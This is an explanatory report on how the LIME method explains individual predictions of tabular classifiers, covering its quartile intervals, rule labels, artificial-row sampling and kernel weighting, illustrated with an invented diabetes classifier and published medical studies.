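# How LIME explains the predictions of tabular classifiers, and what its rules can tell a non-expert

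## Explaining one prediction of a model from the outside

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model without looking inside it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method, and a free software package of the same name applies it to text, images and tables. For a table of measurements, such as patient records, the package prints a short list of lines like "glucose > 140: +0.27", each with an interval and a signed number. Each line looks like a rule, and what a clinician or patient can conclude from it depends on how LIME computes it and on the kind of model being explained.

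### Classifiers, and why some are hard to read

A tabular classifier is a trained model that takes one row of a table and returns a probability for each class. In medicine, the row usually describes a patient, the columns (or features) record things such as age and blood glucose, and the classes might be "diabetes" and "no diabetes". With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so a single number, such as 0.70 for diabetes, is enough to report the prediction.

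According to LIME's GitHub page, the method is "model-agnostic" in that the classifier only has to offer a function that takes rows of data and outputs a probability for each class. This rules out some models, since the package's tabular module, *lime tabular*, stops with an error if a classifier returns only class labels. The function must also accept thousands of rows at a time that belong to no real patient, because LIME works by feeding it such rows.

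Some classifiers hardly need explaining. A decision tree is a series of threshold questions (is glucose above 126? is body mass index above 30?) that ends in a probability, and anyone can follow a small one. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a different sub-sample of the training data. The documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*, a widely used implementation, gives 100 trees as the default, and Ribeiro and colleagues used forests of 1,000. Tracing one patient through a forest of 100 trees means following 100 paths, which may cut the same feature at dozens of different values, and averaging the results. Neural networks are even harder to follow. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a person with full access to a network could check the value of every coefficient and still struggle to say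 how it reached a particular prediction.

Garreau and von Luxburg also show why this matters with a case from Caruana and colleagues (2015). A model that predicted death from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, which makes no medical sense. The likely reason is that asthmatic patients had been treated fastest, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have made asthmatics wait. Checking accuracy on held-out patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because their records contain the same pattern, so someone has to see that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

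One remedy is to use only models that people can read. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) contrasts such models with explanations added after training, which it warns are approximations that can mislead. It also grants that simple scoring systems may lose accuracy on complex data. Freitas da Cruz, Schneider and Schapranow give an idea of the size of that loss in *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Surgery Patients* (2019). They used data from 6,782 hospital admissions for heart surgery, 667 of which were followed by kidney injury, and scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient who developed the injury above one who did not. A single decision tree scored 0.80, logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) 0.84, and an ensemble of more than a hundred small trees 0.90.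 However, the ensemble caught 48% of the injuries in the held-out data, while the single tree caught 66%.

### Imitating the classifier near one case

LIME leaves the opaque classifier unchanged and builds a simple model that imitates it, called a surrogate. The chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook suggests forgetting the training data and imagining only a box that takes in data points and returns predictions, as often as one likes. For a given patient, one can change the glucose value and see what the box returns, then change the body mass index, then both, and so on a few thousand times. The surrogate is fitted to these predictions.

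A surrogate that matched the classifier everywhere would have to be about as complicated as the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore require only local fidelity, which means that the surrogate must match the classifier near the instance, the row whose prediction needs explaining. They illustrate this with a plane that a classifier splits into two regions along a winding border. A straight line cannot follow the whole border, but it can approximate the border fairly well close to one point. A feature can matter a great deal near one patient and little elsewhere, or the reverse, so an explanation of one prediction does not summarize the whole model.

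They write the search for a good surrogate as a single formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols are easier than they look.

- x is the instance, and f is the classifier restricted to one class, so f(x) is the patient's probability of, say, diabetes.
- g is a candidate surrogate and G is the family of candidates. Trees or rule lists would be possible, but the paper works with linear models, which multiply each input by a coefficient and add up the results.
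- πₓ measures closeness to x. It gives each artificial row z (a made-up record) a weight, near 1 if z resembles the instance and near 0 if it does not.
- L is the infidelity, the amount by which g fails to match f on the artificial rows, with close rows counting for more.
- Ω(g) is the complexity of g. For a linear model it can be the number of coefficients that are not zero.
- "argmin" picks the g with the smallest total, and ξ(x) is that g, the explanation. (Garreau and von Luxburg use ξ for the instance itself, which can confuse anyone reading the two papers side by side.)

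For linear surrogates the infidelity is a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall as the distance grows. The classifier takes the full artificial row z as input, whereas the surrogate takes z′, a simplified version made only of ones and zeros. In a text, a one means that a given word is present; in a table, by default, it means that a value lies in the same interval as the patient's. If the classifier returns 0.70 for an artificial row and the surrogate returns 0.60, the squared error is 0.01. This adds 0.009 to the sum if the row has weight 0.9, but only 0.001 if it has weight 0.1.

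The two terms conflict, since extra coefficients usually reduce L but always raise Ω. Ribeiro and colleagues set a limit K on the number of coefficients and treat anything above it as infinitely complex, rather than trading the two off gradually. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they first choose K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit those K by least squares. They concede that if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating the fidelity on the artificial rows and showing it to the user.

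### What Ribeiro and colleagues wanted it for

The LIME paper is about trust, which it divides into trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. It illustrates the first with a drawing of a doctor using a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor then compares this list with what doctors know about flu. The example is hypothetical, and no doctor took part in the paper's experiments.

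The first experiments used product reviews and classifiers simple enough for the researchers to know which features they relied on. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features. To test whether explanations help people choose between models, the researchers trained two classifiers to separate writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the collection that supplied its training data. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts, scored 88.6%. On web pages gathered elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw explanations from both and were good at picking the second. One warning sign they could notice was the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the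 atheism class. A cruder method, which deletes influential words one by one, also helped the workers choose correctly, though less often than LIME did.

Finding faulty features is the use closest to the asthma case. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome, a flaw that is hard to spot in raw data but easy to see when an explanation lists "patient ID". To test whether explanations help people notice such flaws, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw the explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, and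 all the students had taken a course in machine learning.

None of these experiments used tabular data. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the original paper covered text and images, while the tabular version came with the public code. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) found that researchers had rarely evaluated the tabular version. This gap matters because lay readers often can't understand a line from a medical table at sight, as they can a word or a patch of snow.

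In the kidney study, an early clinical example, Freitas da Cruz and colleagues ran LIME on their tree ensemble and published six explanations of five lines each, with labels such as "ELIXHAUSER_SCORE > 7.00" and "20.00 < BUN_DTS_1.0 <= 23.91". The first refers to a score that sums up a patient's other illnesses, and the second to blood urea nitrogen one day before surgery. A score above 7 often went with a higher predicted risk, as a doctor would expect. All six explanations also include a label for blood creatinine, a marker of kidney function, at or below 1.43 three days before surgery. Yet creatinine was missing for half of the patients even one day before surgery, and laboratory values were generally scarcer on earlier days, so for most patients this number was probably an estimate filled in from similar patients. This matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the model, and the accuracy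 figures don't show it. However, the study used only 100 artificial rows per explanation, while the package default is 5,000.

### What LIME prints for a table

LIME's standard output has three panels, which Dieber and Kirrane describe using a model that predicts whether it will rain the next day in Australia. The left panel shows the classifier's own prediction for the instance, here 83% for no rain and 17% for rain. The centre panel lists the rules, each with an interval label, a coefficient and a bar whose colour shows which class the rule favours. Wind gust speed had the longest bar, favouring no rain, and afternoon humidity had the second longest, favouring rain. The right panel is a table of the instance's feature values, such as a maximum temperature of 21.50 degrees, in the same colours.

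The numbers in the centre panel are coefficients of the surrogate, although Dieber and Kirrane call them "feature probabilities". In another of their outputs, humidity alone has 0.31 while the classifier's probability of rain is 0.21, which could not happen if the bars were shares of that probability. The left panel comes from the classifier, the right panel from the patient's record, and only the centre panel from the surrogate. The LIME package's documentation lists options that switch off either outer panel, so a reader may well see only the rule lines.

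With default settings, LIME produces the centre panel in six steps:

1. Cut each continuous feature into intervals at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Generate 5,000 rows by drawing an interval for each feature and then a value inside it.
3. Ask the classifier for its probabilities on every row.
4. Weight each row by how many intervals it shares with the instance.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the weighted answers, keeping at most ten features.
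6. Print the coefficients, largest first, beside the labels of the instance's intervals.

### An invented classifier and patient

Nobody can say what the right explanation is for a real random forest's prediction, so it is hard to tell good explanations from bad ones. Garreau and von Luxburg argue for testing explanation methods first on models that people already understand, because there is little reason to trust a method on a deep network if it fails on a model we understand. The running example in this report therefore uses such a model. The example is invented, and its thresholds have no medical authority.

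The table has eight features. Two of them are blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre, and body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The classifier returns a diabetes risk of 0.70 if glucose is above 126 and BMI is above 30, and 0.10 in every other case. It ignores the remaining six features. The patient has a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 31, so the risk is 0.70. LIME has no access to the rule and can only send rows and collect answers, such as these:

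| Glucose | BMI | Risk returned |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 31 | 0.70 |
| 150 | 29 | 0.10 |
| 120 | 31 | 0.10 |
| 120 | 29 | 0.10 |

A linear surrogate cannot reproduce this rule, even though the rule fits in one sentence. The surrogate has a starting value, an amount it adds when glucose is high, and another it adds when BMI is high. To match the last row of the table, the starting value must be 0.10. To match the second and third rows, the amounts for glucose and BMI must both be zero. The surrogate then predicts 0.10 for the patient in the first row, but the classifier returns 0.70. Any coefficients that LIME prints for this patient must therefore be a compromise among the four cases.

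## How measurements are turned into intervals and rule labels

A linear surrogate for the invented diabetes classifier needs a definition of "high" glucose and "high" BMI. LIME creates one by cutting each continuous feature into intervals before it sends any rows to the classifier, so the definition doesn't come from the classifier. The numbers in the rule lines are the borders of those intervals.

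### Quartiles and label templates

The code for this step is a short module called *discretize* in the LIME package. For each continuous feature, it takes the values in the data that the user supplies, usually the classifier's training data, and finds the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. These three cut points make four intervals, each holding about a quarter of the patients. The module then fills in one of three templates:

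- "feature <= a" for the lowest interval
- "a < feature <= b" for each of the two middle intervals
- "feature > c" for the highest interval

In the invented example, suppose the cut points are 100, 120 and 140 for glucose and 27, 32 and 37 for BMI. LIME then has eight possible labels for these two features:

| Interval | Glucose | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | glucose <= 100.00 | BMI <= 27.00 |
| Second | 100.00 < glucose <= 120.00 | 27.00 < BMI <= 32.00 |
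| Third | 120.00 < glucose <= 140.00 | 32.00 < BMI <= 37.00 |
| Highest | glucose > 140.00 | BMI > 37.00 |

The patient, with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 31, gets the labels "glucose > 140.00" and "27.00 < BMI <= 32.00". None of the eight labels contains the classifier's own thresholds, which are 126 for glucose and 30 for BMI.

A value equal to a cut point belongs to the interval below it, so a glucose of exactly 140 gets the label "120.00 < glucose <= 140.00". The label for the highest interval has no upper limit, so patients with glucose values of 141 and 390 share it, as does a patient whose glucose is higher than any in the supplied data.

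The package's tests list the labels that the module should produce for the measurements of 150 iris flowers. The cut points for petal length are 1.60, 4.35 and 5.10 cm. The flowers were measured only to a tenth of a centimetre, so none has a recorded petal length of 4.35 cm. That number is the midpoint between the two middle values, 4.3 and 4.4. A threshold in a medical rule can likewise be a value that no patient had.

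LIME rounds every cut point to two decimals in its labels but sorts patients by the unrounded numbers. If the true cut point for creatinine is 1.4286, a patient with exactly 1.43 lies above it and gets the label "creatinine > 1.43", which is false as printed. Rounding is a bigger problem for features with very small values. Suppose the cut points for troponin, a marker of heart damage, are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.014 nanograms per millilitre. The label for the third interval is then "0.01 < troponin <= 0.01", which no number can satisfy. Giving the column in nanograms per litre would avoid this, because the cut points would become 3, 6 and 14. LIME doesn't add units, so a reader sees them only if the column's name includes them, as in "petal length (cm)".

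Under the default settings, a feature has at most four intervals. It has fewer when cut points coincide, because the module merges them. This happens when many patients share a value. If more than half of the patients had no previous admissions, the 25th and 50th percentiles are both 0, and at least one interval disappears. Filling in missing values can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital lacks creatinine for 60% of its patients and enters the median, 1.10, for all of them. Of all the patients, 20% have values below the median and 20% above, so all three percentiles equal 1.10. The feature then has only two labels, and "creatinine <= 1.10" covers 80% of the patients, including the 60% whose values were missing.

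### Categories and undeclared yes/no columns

Quartiles make no sense for a column such as sex or blood group. The user can declare such columns as categorical and name their codes, and LIME then prints a label such as "sex=female". Without the names, it prints the code, as in "sex=1". According to the LIME documentation, the package treats every column as continuous unless the user declares it categorical.

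Forgetting to declare a yes/no column produces some odd labels. Most medical tables store "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and the module calculates percentiles of these zeros and ones like those of any other measurement. If 5% of the patients have had a stroke, all three percentiles are 0. Everyone without a stroke gets the label "stroke <= 0.00", which simply means "no stroke". What the labels look like depends on how common the "yes" is:

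| Share of patients with a 1 | Cut points after merging | Label for a 0 | Label for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 0 | stroke <= 0.00 | stroke > 0.00 |
| Between 25% and 75% | 0 and 1 | stroke <= 0.00 | 0.00 < stroke <= 1.00 |
| Over 75% | 1 | stroke <= 1.00 | stroke <= 1.00 |

The last row of the table shows a fault in the explanation, not just an ugly label. When more than three quarters of the patients have a 1, the only cut point is 1, and both zeros and ones lie at or below it. All patients then fall into one interval, so the feature does not vary in the surrogate's data and its coefficient is zero, however heavily the classifier relies on it. In a population where 90% do not smoke, a column called "non-smoker" could drop out of an explanation for this reason. The same information in a column called "smoker" would give two proper intervals. Declaring the column as categorical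 avoids the problem.

Undeclared columns with more than two codes are misleading in another way. If a hospital numbers its wards from 1 to 12, LIME may print "ward <= 4.00", which groups four wards that may have nothing in common except low numbers.

### From measurements to ones and zeros

The intervals also determine what the surrogate can learn, because it receives only the ones and zeros of z′ and never the measurements themselves. For a categorical feature, the entry is 1 if the row has the patient's category. Here are the patient and three artificial rows, all with the same values for the other six features:

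| Glucose | BMI | Risk returned | Entry for glucose | Entry for BMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 31 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 145 | 28 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 135 | 31 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 31 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

The surrogate receives the same input for the first two rows, so it must predict the same risk for both, although the classifier returns 0.70 for one and 0.10 for the other. The last two rows have the same problem. Glucose values of 135 and 80 both become 0, although 135 is close to the patient's value and above the classifier's threshold, while 80 is far below that threshold.

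A zero therefore means only that a value falls outside the patient's interval. For the patient's BMI interval, 27 to 32, the zeros include both thin patients with a BMI of 20 and severely obese ones with a BMI of 42. The rule line for BMI compares the patient's interval with all the others combined, and the output never shows the labels of those other intervals.

### Where the thresholds come from

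According to the LIME documentation, a user first sets up an "explainer" with a table of data, and the default code computes the cut points from that table. The classifier is used only later, when the user asks for an explanation of a particular row, so the cut points can't come from it. The explainer uses the same cut points for every patient.

The table that supplies the quartiles does not have to be the one the classifier was trained on, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. A hospital that buys a finished model might well use data from its own patients. Suppose a diabetes clinic does this with the invented classifier, and its glucose quartiles are 130, 155 and 190. The patient with a glucose of 150 now gets the label "130.00 < glucose <= 155.00" instead of "glucose > 140.00". In a screening programme for healthy young adults, with quartiles of 85, 92 and 99, the label would be "glucose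 > 99.00". The patient, the classifier and the predicted risk of 0.70 are the same in all three places. A reader who took the printed number for the model's cut-off would get a different wrong cut-off in each place.

The default procedure doesn't use clinical guidelines either. A printed threshold describes the supplied population, even if it happens to lie near a recognized limit. In the kidney study, for example, LIME printed "ELIXHAUSER_SCORE > 7.00" for a score of other illnesses. If the researchers kept the default intervals, the 7 means that roughly a quarter of the patients in their table scored higher. It doesn't mean that doctors consider 7 dangerous or that the model uses it as a cutoff for danger.

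LIME can also work without a table of patients if the user enters the cut points directly, together with the averages and spreads that LIME needs to generate artificial rows. This is useful when a hospital wants explanations for a model but is not allowed to see the records behind it. The printed thresholds then depend on the choices of whoever prepared those numbers.

### Other ways to cut a feature

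Quartiles are only the default. The package also offers deciles, which cut a feature into as many as ten intervals, and an "entropy" option that uses the known outcomes in the supplied data. Users can write their own rule for choosing cut points or switch discretisation off. For an iris flower with a petal 4.5 cm long, the labels in the package's tests differ as follows:

| Setting | Maximum number of intervals | Label for a petal of 4.5 cm |
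|---|---|---|
| Quartile (default) | 4 | 4.35 < petal length (cm) <= 5.10 |
| Decile | 10 | 4.35 < petal length (cm) <= 4.64 |
| Entropy | 8 | 4.45 < petal length (cm) <= 4.75 |
| No discretisation | none | petal length (cm) |

Deciles give narrower ranges than quartiles, so a label describes the patient more closely. But out of 5,000 artificial rows, about 1,250 fall into any one quartile interval and only about 500 into a decile interval, so LIME has less data for estimating the interval's effect. Garreau and von Luxburg also found cases in which increasing the number of intervals from four to five reduced coefficients to zero.

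The entropy option fits a small decision tree to each feature separately. The tree splits the feature at the value that best separates the outcome classes, then splits each part again, up to three levels deep, which gives at most eight intervals. If there is no useful split, the module cuts the feature once, at the median. On the iris data, the lowest entropy cut for petal length is 2.45 cm, which falls between one species, whose petals are all shorter than 2 cm, and the other two, whose petals are at least 3 cm long. The lowest quartile cut, 1.60 cm, divides the short-petalled species. Entropy cuts therefore often make more sense to someone who knows the subject. They are based on the recorded outcomes, not the classifier's predictions, unless the user passes in the predicted classes instead. Without any labels, the option stops with an error.

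With a custom rule, a hospital could put guideline thresholds into the labels. A clinician might find "glucose > 126.00" easier to use than a quartile. However, the person who set up LIME would have supplied that threshold, so it would not show whether the classifier's prediction changes there.

Switching discretisation off removes the thresholds, leaving only the feature's name and a coefficient in the rule line. The coefficient refers to a rise of one standard deviation in the measurement. The surrogate can then distinguish a glucose value of 135 from one of 80, but it models risk as rising or falling in a straight line. The rule line is also harder for lay readers to understand, because they have to know how much one standard deviation of glucose is. An entry in the package's list of planned work describes discretising as "definitely more interpretable" and includes a request for better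 alternatives.

Other LIME software handles intervals differently. Garreau and von Luxburg mention *localModel*, an R package that computes new intervals for each instance, and *iml*, which does not discretise at all. A threshold in a published LIME figure is therefore hard to interpret without the package's name and settings.

### One explanation for everyone in the same intervals

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, under the default procedure, two patients who fall into the same interval on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random noise. LIME uses a patient's measurements to look up the patient's intervals, which then determine which entries are ones and how much each artificial row counts. The artificial values themselves come from the supplied data. The exact measurements enter the fit only through the patient's own row, which the package adds as the first of the 5,000.

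They also checked the result on a smooth non-linear model trained on wine measurements. They explained one wine, then drew others at random from the same intervals and explained those. The explanations differed from one another no more than those from repeated runs on a single wine.

A table with eight continuous features and four intervals each has 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations of intervals, and LIME has one explanation for each. This makes the explanations somewhat stable, since a small measurement error usually leaves a patient in the same intervals. But the classifier's predictions can vary a great deal within one combination, and then the surrogate's single prediction can't be right for every patient in that combination.

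A second patient in the invented example has a glucose of 150, a BMI of 29, and otherwise the same values as the first patient. The classifier gives the first patient, whose BMI is 31, a risk of 0.70 and the second a risk of 0.10. Both have the labels "glucose > 140.00" and "27.00 < BMI <= 32.00", with the same coefficients apart from noise. Someone who saw only the rule lines could not tell which patient has the high predicted risk. The panel with the classifier's own prediction would show the difference, but the rules would not explain it.

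Two nearly identical patients can get different explanations if a boundary falls between them. At a glucose of 150, the classifier gives patients with a BMI of 32.0 and 32.1 the same risk, 0.70. But the second patient's label is "32.00 < BMI <= 37.00", so the entry for BMI marks a different set of artificial rows. In the first patient's interval, only rows with a BMI above 30 can return the high risk. In the second patient's interval, every row with a glucose above 126 returns it, so BMI gets a larger coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps could explain why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that LIME's explanations could change a lot between very similar instances.

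For users who believe that the exact value matters, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend either more and thinner intervals or no discretisation at all. Thinner intervals mean that fewer dissimilar patients share an explanation, but they also add boundaries. In the invented example, an extra cut at a BMI of 30 would separate the two patients with BMIs of 29 and 31. Anyone choosing that cut would need to know the classifier's threshold already, and a random forest may have dozens of thresholds for the same feature.

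## How LIME generates and weights artificial patients

Once the intervals are set, LIME generates 4,999 artificial patients by default and sends them to the classifier along with the real patient's record.

### Drawing an artificial row

Garreau and von Luxburg set out the default procedure in detail. LIME fills in a row one feature at a time:

1. It picks one of the feature's intervals at random. An interval's chance equals its share of the patients in the supplied data, so for quartile intervals it is about one quarter.
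2. It draws a value inside that interval from a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve cut off at the interval's borders. The curve takes its centre and spread from the real patients in the interval.
3. It notes a 1 if the interval is the patient's own and a 0 if it isn't.

When every feature has a value, LIME sends the row to the classifier and stores the probability that comes back. For the invented diabetes patient, who has a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 31, four of the rows might look like this:

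| Glucose interval drawn | Glucose | BMI interval drawn | BMI | Risk returned | Features outside the patient's intervals (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 158 | Second | 31 | 0.70 | 4 |
| Highest | 172 | Lowest | 24 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Third | 131 | Third | 34 | 0.70 | 7 |
| Lowest | 88 | Highest | 41 | 0.10 | 8 |

The default sampler draws values only from within the range of the supplied data, so for "glucose > 140.00" it draws nothing above the highest glucose in the table. The bell curve fits the real values in that interval only roughly. Real readings above 140 are usually most common just above 140 and become rarer as glucose rises, but the curve peaks at their average, which might be 180. Garreau and von Luxburg warn that truncated normal distributions are a poor fit for data with many extreme values, and they knew of no version of tabular LIME that offered a better alternative.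 The curve also produces fractions for features that should be whole numbers, so an artificial patient may have 1.4 previous admissions.

For a categorical feature, LIME draws each category at its frequency in the data. If 5% of the patients in the data have had a stroke, only about 250 of the 5,000 artificial patients will have had one. To explain a prediction for a stroke patient, LIME has to estimate the effect of stroke from those 250.

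By default, LIME draws artificial patients from the same distribution regardless of which patient it is explaining, so someone with a glucose of 80 would get rows from the same distribution as someone with a glucose of 150. Only the weights make the explanation local. Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, describes this as global sampling followed by weighting, and points out that a local method doesn't have to work this way.

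### The weight of a row

The weight depends on m, the number of features on which the row falls outside the patient's interval:

weight = exp(−m / (2σ²)), with σ = 0.75√d

Here d is the number of features and σ is the kernel width. This formula differs from the closeness formula in the original LIME paper in two ways. It uses m for the squared distance, since the two are equal for rows of ones and zeros, and the package takes the square root of the original expression, which puts the 2 in the denominator.

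LIME's default width is 0.75√d, according to its code and its documentation, which gives the width as "sqrt (number of columns) * 0.75". Garreau and von Luxburg write √(0.75d) instead. For eight features, the package's width is 2.12 and theirs would be 2.45. Their mathematical results hold for any width, so the slip doesn't affect them, but anyone who uses their formula to calculate weights will get values that are too high.

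Substituting the width into the formula gives exp(−0.89 · m/d), so the weight depends only on the share of mismatched features, whether there are 8 features or 80. A row that differs from the patient in every feature still has a weight of 0.41, and one that differs in three quarters of them has a weight of 0.51.

Three quarters is also the typical case, because each feature has a three-in-four chance of landing outside the patient's interval. For eight features with four equally likely intervals each, the 5,000 rows divide up as follows:

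| Features outside the patient's intervals | Weight | Expected number of rows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 115 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 433 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1,038 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 1,557 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 1,335 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 501 |

A row has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching the patient on all eight intervals, so 5,000 rows contain fewer than 0.1 matches on average, not counting the patient's own record. In about 93% of runs, there are none. With 30 features, the chance that a row matches falls to about one in a billion billion.

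### How local the result is

The weights make the surrogate only slightly local. Rows that differ from the patient in at least five of the eight features make up 89% of the sample and still have 85% of the total weight. For a single feature such as glucose, a quarter of the rows fall into the patient's interval, and weighting raises their share to 27%. With 30 features instead of eight, the share rises to less than 26%. The surrogate is therefore fitted to close to the whole range of patients in the table, with slightly more weight on those who resemble the patient in question.

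Every feature also counts equally toward the weights, whether or not the classifier uses it. In the invented example, a row that matches the patient on glucose and BMI, but on none of the six features that the classifier ignores, has a weight of 0.51. A row that matches on those six features but on neither glucose nor BMI has a weight of 0.80, although it is much less useful for explaining why this patient's risk is high. Adding irrelevant columns to a table makes this mismatch worse.

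LIME also doesn't consider how close a row's value for a feature is to the patient's, because it computes the weights from the same ones and zeros that the surrogate receives. For a patient with a BMI of 31, a row with a BMI of 32.1 loses as much weight as a row with a BMI of 45.

A smaller kernel width would make the explanation more local but leave hardly any rows to fit it to. Kopper found in simulations that very small widths gave unstable coefficients, while large ones turned the surrogate into a summary of the whole model. The sign of a coefficient can change as the width increases. Kopper suggests using the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients, but the best width differed from case to case, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that tuning it is particularly hard when there are many features.

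Published explanations can use very different widths. DIANNA, a package that wraps LIME, has a default width of 25, according to its *Source code for lime_tabular*. With eight features, a row that differs from the patient in all of them still has a weight of 0.99 at that width, so the weighting has practically no effect. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and only 200 rows per explanation. That study did not redraw intervals, but if it had, a single mismatch would have cut a row's weight to about 10⁻²², and only the patient's own record would have had any practical influence on the explanation.

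### Patients who could not exist

Because LIME draws every feature separately, it ignores all connections between them. Suppose a table has columns for height, weight and BMI. LIME may generate an impossible patient who is 1.60 metres tall, weighs 50 kilograms and has a BMI of 38. The BMI for that height and weight is 19.5.

Blood values can contradict each other in the same way. Haemoglobin and haematocrit both reflect the amount of red blood cells, and real patients are nearly always low on both or high on both. Because LIME draws each value independently, one falls in its lowest quarter and the other in its highest in one row out of eight, or about 625 rows per explanation.

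The classifier will also return a probability for these rows, but it may be meaningless. In a random forest, some trees would split on the impossible patient's weight and give the prediction for a thin patient, while others would split on BMI and give the prediction for an obese one. The average would fall somewhere in between. The training data contained no such patients, so the forest was never fitted to give sensible predictions for them, and no accuracy test would reveal bad ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, argues that LIME's explanations often fail because the surrogate fits the model's arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic rows. Such rows also make it possible to produce misleading explanations deliberately.

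Rows with strange combinations of values can cause problems when LIME explains a model trained on real records, which is the kind of model people want explained. They do no harm with the invented diabetes rule, because that rule applies to any combination of values.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often LIME generates unrealistic rows, using census records with six features, including age, occupation and marital status. Burger built a detector that flags a row if it lies unusually far from its nearest real neighbours. It flagged 35.9% of the rows that LIME generated, compared with 10.1% of real records that it had not seen before. Only 0.2% of LIME's rows broke a physical limit, for example by having a negative age. Discretisation was off in this test, so LIME drew the numerical values from bell curves with no cut-offs, and the default setting might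 do somewhat better.

The problem is worse when features are more strongly correlated. In another test, Burger took pairs of measurements from a breast-cancer dataset and added independent noise to each measurement. For the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei, which are almost perfectly correlated, 66.4% of the resulting rows were unusual. Noise that preserved the correlation reduced this to 11.7%. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, about 7% of rows were unusual with either kind of noise. Medical tables often contain closely related columns, such as the same blood test on consecutive days, so their columns are more likely to resemble radius and perimeter than radius and texture.

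### Sampling closer to the patient

The LIME package's *sample_around_instance* option draws continuous values from a bell curve centred on the patient's own measurements. It works only when discretisation, which groups continuous values into intervals, is switched off. If discretisation is left on, LIME uses the default sampler without any warning.

With this option, the rows are centred on the patient's own values, but the interval labels are lost. The rows are still spread widely, because the curve's standard deviation is that of the whole table. If it is 30 for glucose, about a third of the rows for a patient with a glucose of 150 will lie below 120 or above 180. The features are also still independent of one another, and their values can now fall outside the range of the data.

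Going beyond the range is a serious problem for columns where most people have a zero, such as previous admissions or cigarettes per day. Adding symmetrical noise to a zero gives a negative number half of the time. With two such columns, three quarters of the rows contain at least one negative value. Burger found a similar share of impossible rows, 72.9%, in census data that included capital gains and capital losses. Noise that preserved the correlations did no better, at 73.2%, because it can also fall below zero.

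The documentation also lists Latin hypercube sampling as an alternative to ordinary random draws. IDAES's *Latin Hypercube Sampling (LHS)*, a guide from an engineering toolkit, explains that the method divides the range into bins of equal probability for more even coverage. For 5,000 rows, it draws one value from each of 5,000 bins of a feature's distribution. Exactly 1,250 values then fall into the top quarter, whereas with ordinary draws the number typically varies by about 30 in either direction. This removes some of the chance variation between runs with little extra computation. But the rows are no closer to the patient, and they can still contain impossible combinations of values.

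R users have a separate package, also called lime, which also cuts features into four quantile intervals by default, according to its help page, *Create a model explanation function based on training data*. If the user switches the intervals off, the package draws values from a density estimate, a smoothed histogram of the real data, according to the change log published by tidymodels. This preserves the shape of a feature with two peaks or a long tail of high values, which a bell curve would lose. Like the Python package, it ignores connections between features when it draws values.

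The R package also measures closeness differently. Its default, according to the manual for lime, is the Gower distance, which averages the differences over all features and can handle tables that mix measurements and categories. For a measurement, the difference is a fraction of the feature's range. For a category, it is 0 or 1. If glucose in the table runs from 60 to 390, a row with a value of 135 differs from the patient's 150 by 0.05, and a row with a value of 80 differs by 0.21. LIME's default weights treat the two values alike. However, extreme values stretch the range, so a single patient with a glucose of 1,000 would make everyone else's values look much closer together. Users can raise the distance to a chosen power to change how quickly rows lose weight.

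*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) builds the weights into the sampling. The paper deals mainly with images, where LIME hides random segments of a picture and uses a very small kernel width. With 20 segments, hiding one cuts a sample's weight to about one ten-millionth, so nearly all samples have almost no effect on the explanation. One version of GLIME draws pictures similar to the original more often and then weights every sample equally. In principle it arrives at the same explanation as LIME, but it needs far fewer samples. On photographs, 200 to 400 samples were enough for stable results, while LIME at its default width was still unstable with more than 2,000.

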